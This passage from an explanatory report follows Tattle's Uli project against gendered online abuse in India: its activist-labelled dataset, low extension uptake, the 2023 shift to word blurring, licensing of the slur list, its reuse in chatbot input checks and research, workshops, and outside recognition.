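The 2023 scores appear to be the latest published on the Uli data. Newer systems use other data. *UnityAI Guard* (2025) reports an average F1 of 84.23% for detecting toxic text in seven Indian languages, after training on 567,000 examples. *GS_DravidianLangTech@2025* (2025) covers abuse of women in Tamil and Malayalam YouTube comments. Neither result is comparable with Uli's. The 2023 scores are also of little use for judging current language models, which can apply a written definition of abuse without training on thousands of labelled tweets.

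### What the activists added, and whether the method could grow

In June 2024, Arora and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award for the dataset paper at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, part of a major computational linguistics conference. Their main argument for expert annotators is that people who have faced abuse should define it. They also cite an earlier Twitter study in which systems trained on feminist activists' labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels.

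Uli had no comparison group of ordinary annotators, so nobody can say how much better its labels are. Modest outside evidence suggests that it matters who does the labelling. In a pilot study with crowd workers, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* found that annotators' ethnicity appeared related to how they labelled sexism, but their underlying attitudes did not. Uli's clearest gain is probably the directed question, which accounts for insults that contain no gendered words but can still be part of gendered abuse.

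The annotators could see little of the context that interviewees had stressed in 2021, and their expertise could not replace it. The dataset also contains only text, so a model trained on it would not flag a degrading picture with a harmless caption. Extending the method to memes and video would require annotators to look at the pictures as well.

Extending the labelling to ten languages would be difficult. At the same staffing, the project would need 50 to 60 activists to label 80,000 posts, and team members who could choose local examples for each guideline. Arora and colleagues doubt that they could have had speakers of ten languages on the core team, and say that balancing participation against limited time and money has "non-obvious answers". The sampling method is another obstacle because it relies on existing abuse datasets, which are scarcest in the languages that most need a new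 one.

Funding and recruitment are also difficult. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that Tattle's higher pay made its bids look expensive, and that funders were unlikely to support larger datasets on the same terms. Some journalists Tattle approached had faced physical violence, and one asked why online abuse was a problem worth solving. It might be cheaper to have activists write the guideline and label a small test set in each language, and have models do most of the labelling. The activists would still decide what counts as abuse, but would read far less of it.

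## How Uli was used and received, and what changed after launch

Very few people installed Uli. DW Akademie counted 80 downloads by May 2023, about ten months after the launch. The browser stores give later figures, and the last three in this table come from websites that track the Chrome store:

| Date | Listing | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Tattle's Chrome listing | 54 |
| 19 August 2025 | Tattle's Firefox listing | 9 |
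| 19 April 2026 | Tattle's Chrome listing | 58 |
| 6 June 2026 | Tattle's Chrome listing | 63 |
| 3 August 2026 | Tattle's Chrome listing | 55 |

According to Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers at Google, the store's public user figure is the number of Chrome installations that checked for updates within seven days, not the number of downloads. He was replying on a Google forum to Snoooz AI (2025), *extension download count not updating in weeks*, which asked why its own extension had 960 downloads but only 203 users on its public page. Uli's total downloads could therefore be well above 55 if many people tried it and removed it. The figure also doesn't measure how much people use the extension, since someone who installed it and never opens X counts as much as someone who relies on it every day.

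The Firefox count of 9 users is probably too low. Mozilla's *Improvements to Statistics Processing on AMO* (2020) explains that the count comes from telemetry, the usage data that Firefox sends to Mozilla, which people can switch off. One developer complained that this method had roughly halved the counts for two add-ons. Even if Uli's true number of Firefox users were twice the count, the two stores together would have fewer than 100 installations, compared with the roughly fifty people Tattle consulted before building the tool. Some of those installations probably belong to people who work on the project.

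### What users said

Uli has two ratings in the Chrome store and one in the Firefox store, all five stars, but these are too few to draw much from. The most useful comments come from DW Akademie's interviews with two women at Point of View.

Debarati, the activist who found that Uli missed some offensive comments, was still thrilled by the idea. She said that women, girls, and queer and trans people often told her they wanted more control over what they saw online. She reported the problem to Tattle and planned to explore the extension once Tattle had fixed it, and possibly use it in her work with these groups.

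Her colleague Afrah had used Uli for over four months and said it worked well. Twitter had begun to show her tweets from accounts she didn't follow, and the extension had helped her hide "a few of them". Both women could be right, since a filter can catch some abuse and miss the rest. It is unclear which feature Afrah meant. If it was tweet redaction, she lost it about two months after the article appeared.

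DW Akademie also reports that journalists found redaction very useful because it shielded them from everyday abuse and helped them engage with their community. This claim comes from Prabhakar, not from the journalists, and is hard to reconcile with what Tattle wrote soon afterwards.

### The change of course in 2023

After the launch, the team spent about six months demonstrating Uli, raising money and planning the next version. In its July 2023 newsletter, Tattle concluded that redaction and archiving, "while exciting", did not fit well with how people used social media. Most people used phone apps, and Uli ran only in a browser. The activists and researchers consulted in 2021 were also more varied than the team had assumed. Some were creators, some were "more like reporters" and others mostly read. Tattle wrote that it had designed "a little bit for many people's needs, but not perfectly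 for anybody's".

The phone problem alone could explain most of the low numbers. A browser extension cannot change what the Twitter or Instagram app displays, so Uli cannot help a woman who reads abusive replies on her phone, however good its list is. The team might have found this out in 2021 by asking participants which device they used. The other half of the diagnosis is more about features. Someone who runs a page with thousands of followers has to deal with the comments under her own posts, whereas a reader only wants to avoid seeing certain things.

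Tattle immediately made two changes to the extension, neither of which helped people on phones. It switched off tweet redaction and extended word blurring from Twitter to all websites. Tattle said it needed to prioritise staff effort and computing resources, and did not mention the model's accuracy. Word blurring needs no server, so relying on it was a sensible way for a small organisation to save resources. But without redaction, Uli could no longer hide abuse that contained no listed word, and it no longer used the model trained on the activists' labels.

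Tattle also began working with four feminist organisations. Khabar Lahariya (run by Chambal Media) and Feminism in India are media organisations that attract abuse for what they publish, and Tattle wanted to know whether Uli could help them handle hostile responses. With members of Point of View, Tattle studied how private and "official" uses of social media overlap. Nazariya worked with Point of View on the slur metadata.

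Working with media organisations was a small reversal. Two months earlier, Prabhakar had told DW Akademie that news organisations were potential users but not a priority, because Tattle had found it hard to earn money from them. As partners, they could help the team design for newsrooms without becoming customers. Tattle's *The Collective Journey Continues* (2024) reports that by May 2024 the four organisations had helped to build the slur list and were annotating it in online sessions. The post does not mention any new feature for handling comments on a newsroom's page, so the partnership seems to have improved the list more than the extension.

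According to DW Akademie, Tattle's two-year plan was to extend Uli to other platforms, add slurs in more Indian languages, and filter images and video. Tattle extended it to other platforms within months and began adding languages with Malayalam, but Uli still filters only text.

### Who should pay for the data

Until 2023, Tattle gave away everything it made for Uli, including the code, the model and the slur list. It began to doubt this policy after social media companies cut their trust and safety teams, and argued that the companies should pay to use the data for moderation.

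The Mozilla Foundation accepted Tattle into the 2023 cohort of its Data Futures Lab, a programme for experiments in how communities control and share data. Tattle's task was to work out who should have access to the crowdsourced data, on what terms, and how to divide any revenue among the contributors.

Dividing payment for the word list among its contributors would be hard. If a platform paid 630,000 rupees for the list of 630 words, Tattle could simply give contributors 1,000 rupees a word, but a woman who spent two hours explaining how people use words that others had submitted would get nothing. Paying for time would reward her, but Tattle would need records of who did what, going back to the first 30 contributors in 2021. The user accounts added in 2025 make such records easier to keep for new contributions.

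The case for charging for the list is strongest where a large company saves money by using volunteers' work. The argument that a fee would protect people is weaker, because a company that has just dismissed its safety staff may well go without the list if it has to pay. A fee could also deter researchers and small platforms, unless Tattle charged only large companies. But a free list gives companies another reason not to hire people who speak Tamil or Hindi.

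The enlarged list was ultimately released as an open-source resource, as the Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* (2024) announced in April. The Digital Public Goods Alliance lists two licences for Uli: GPL-3.0, which covers the extension's code, and CC-BY-4.0, which presumably covers the data. CC-BY-4.0 lets anyone use the material, including for profit, as long as they give credit. Tattle can't withdraw that permission for versions it has already released, though it could set different terms for later ones.

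The April 2024 announcement also states that trust and safety teams use the data to detect harmful content in Indian languages, but it names no company. If so, they are using it under terms that do not require payment, which Tattle had objected to a year earlier. Tattle's log of Uli events through April 2025 lists grants and releases but no sale of data.

The Data Futures Lab no longer exists as a separate programme. *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2024), a case study that Siegel Family Endowment presented jointly with the Lab, says that the Lab ran from 2021 to 2024 and that the Mozilla Foundation has taken over its approach to funding. Tattle has continued to discuss the question elsewhere, including in a September 2025 talk called "Rethinking Data Contracts for Open Source AI".

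### Other uses of the slur list

People can also use Uli's open word list without the extension. The creators who typed abusive words by hand into Meta's "hidden words" filter could copy them from the list instead, and the filter would work in the phone apps that Uli cannot reach. Tattle pointed out the connection between the list and the filter in 2023, but its log contains no example of anyone copying words this way.

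The clearest outside use came from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, and Global Witness, an international campaigning organisation. They wanted to know how YouTube and Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter, handled hate speech against women before the 2024 general election. According to Tattle, they used the slur list to find real examples in English and Hindi. Global Witness says the researchers chose content that clearly broke the companies' own rules and, in November 2023, reported 79 YouTube videos and 23 Koo posts through the platforms' tools.

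The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Letting hate flourish* (2024) cites Uli's website. Elliott (2024) reported in the WIRED article *Hate Speech Proliferates on YouTube in India, Research Finds* that YouTube and one other platform continued to allow hate speech.

This was a good use for a word list because a person judged each result before reporting it. An innocent video that happened to contain a listed word would take the researchers a minute to rule out, while in the extension the same mistake hides a word from the reader. The method can't measure how common hate speech is on either platform, since it mainly finds content that contains known slurs. Neither organisation appears among the funders and partners that Tattle named in 2024, so their choice of the list is better evidence of its usefulness than a funder's praise.

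The list has also grown to include slurs in Filipino, contributed by participants in an online module on gendered abuse of women politicians that Tattle taught in October 2024. Tattle had planned a separate list of abuse aimed at politicians of marginalised genders that year, but its general log, which runs to February 2026, does not mention its release.

### Checking messages to chatbots

From 2025, Tattle also used the slur list to check what people type into chatbots run by Indian non-profit organisations. It did this with Project Tech4Dev, which builds open-source technology for such organisations. In its workshop slides, Tattle sets out the route of a message through the first version:

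1. The user types a message in a chat interface such as Glific, which sends the text to Tattle's program.
2. The program looks for words from the slur list. If it finds one, it asks the user to enter a different question, and the message goes no further.
3. If there is no match, Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checks the message. If the model classifies it as unsafe, the user gets the same request.
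4. The program then compares the message with a custom list of words and phrases that suit the organisation's work. A match here sends the message to the organisation's staff for review.
5. A message that passes all three checks goes to an OpenAI model, which writes the answer.

The program also returns the reason for its decision, so the organisation can see whether the slur list, Llama Guard or its own list stopped the message. Word matching is faster than running a language model, which is probably why it comes first.

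A false match does more harm in the chatbot than in the browser, because the chatbot rejects the whole message instead of hiding one word. If a girl writes that boys at school call her a slur and asks what she should do, the program finds the word and tells her to ask something else. Llama Guard cannot correct the mistake because the message never reaches it. The program could avoid this by sending slur matches to staff, as it already does with the custom list, but they would have to answer quickly.

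Tattle later studied chatbot data from two grassroots organisations to see which problems came up. In December 2025 it released three checks, which detect slurs, remove personal information and reduce assumptions about a user's gender. By April 2026, it had built five of six planned checks. The full set also covers toxicity, whether a question is on topic and whether the answer is relevant. Tattle reports that users accidentally type in phone numbers or their Aadhaar number (India's national identity number), which the program can now mask.

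Tattle wrote in the same post that it was using "the Uli dataset" to detect toxicity. The name could refer to the tweets that activists labelled, which would mean their labels were in use again after tweet redaction ended. But Tattle sometimes uses the same name for the slur list.

Tattle expects these chatbots to reach hundreds of thousands of users, far more than the extension ever had. The post gives no figures for how many messages the checks stop or how often they are wrong. *Building Resposible AI for Social sector*, Project Tech4Dev's page for a webinar that 55 people attended, lists The Apprentice Project's experiments with the checks as a planned topic. Those results would be a first indication of how the checks work outside Tattle.

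### Workshops and the redesign

Workshops have reached more people than the extension. The idea for them came from two teachers, who suggested that Uli could help students understand abusive language. Kaustubha says Tattle built several of the 2025 features to support the workshops. Tattle held one at Kalindi College in February 2025 and another with students at Sajhe Sapne that May. In March 2026, Tattle reported that over 500 people had taken part in the previous six months, at places including Delhi University, a Delhi government school and a university in Coimbatore.

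Each session lasts two hours. Participants discuss slurs they have seen online, what the words mean and how they target marginalised communities. They also learn how to report abuse.

In Tattle's *Slur, Safety and Social Media*, the organisers of the Coimbatore session recall that both men and women held strong and varied views on gender-based abuse. Some participants asked whether people exaggerated the problem, and others insisted that it was serious. Participants reacted to the Tamil slurs from Uli's list with shock and nervous chuckles, and were reluctant to discuss them. This is some evidence for Tattle's belief that people rarely examine such words openly. Attendance figures don't show whether a two-hour session changes how anyone behaves online.

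The workshops don't seem to have produced many lasting users. Uli had 54 Chrome users in March 2025 and 58 in April 2026, just after the six months in which 500 people attended them. Participants who mostly use phones would have had little reason to install the extension.

In the same March 2026 post, Tattle announced a redesign meant to bring its scattered Uli projects together on one platform, make the slur lists easier to browse and support phones better. The extension had not been updated by August, when both the Chrome tracker and Tattle's Firefox listing still showed version 0.2.4, from May 2025. But the redesign mainly concerns the website and Uli Community, which Tattle could update without releasing a new version of the extension, so the store pages don't show whether that work is finished.

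### Recognition from outside

On 29 August 2024, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Uli to its register. (Tattle's log gives the date as June, but the Alliance's records show that Tattle applied on 1 August.) Reviewers check criteria such as open licensing, clear ownership, documentation, privacy and relevance to the United Nations' development goals, relying partly on what the applicant tells them. A project can pass with very few users, and the status does not mean that anyone measured whether Uli reduces harm.

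Uli hasTwice had trouble with one criterion, platform independence, which concerns whether a project depends on closed technology that users could not replace. The problem was probably Amazon's S3 storage service, since Uli's entry names it and lists MinIO and Ceph as open alternatives. In August 2024, the first-level reviewer failed Uli on this criterion, but a second-level reviewer passed it after consulting an expert.

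In July 2025, Tattle applied to renew Uli's listing as a digital public good. On 26 January 2026, a different first-level reviewer passed Uli on everything except platform independence. This failure is provisional, because the public record showed no second-level decision by 30 November 2026 and the register still listed Uli on the basis of the 2024 evaluation. If the technology has not changed, the second-level reviewer will most likely overturn the failure again.

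Most of the other public praise came from organisations that had helped to make Uli. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, had advised Tattle every two weeks and completed a security review. It wrote that it had helped Tattle make Twitter "a safer place" for people of marginalised genders, but offered no evidence about safety on the platform. GitHub, which had supported Uli through a scheme for community managers, featured it on its weekly programme in July 2024. In an April 2024 announcement, the Mozilla Foundation, a funder, still credited Uli with hiding problematic posts, nine months after Tattle had switched that feature off.

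Independent recognition went mainly to the dataset rather than the extension. The dataset paper's 2024 award was for its annotation method. Tattle's Uli log also lists a prize from the Global Fact conference in June 2024, but it went to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a separate project for which Tattle provides the technology.
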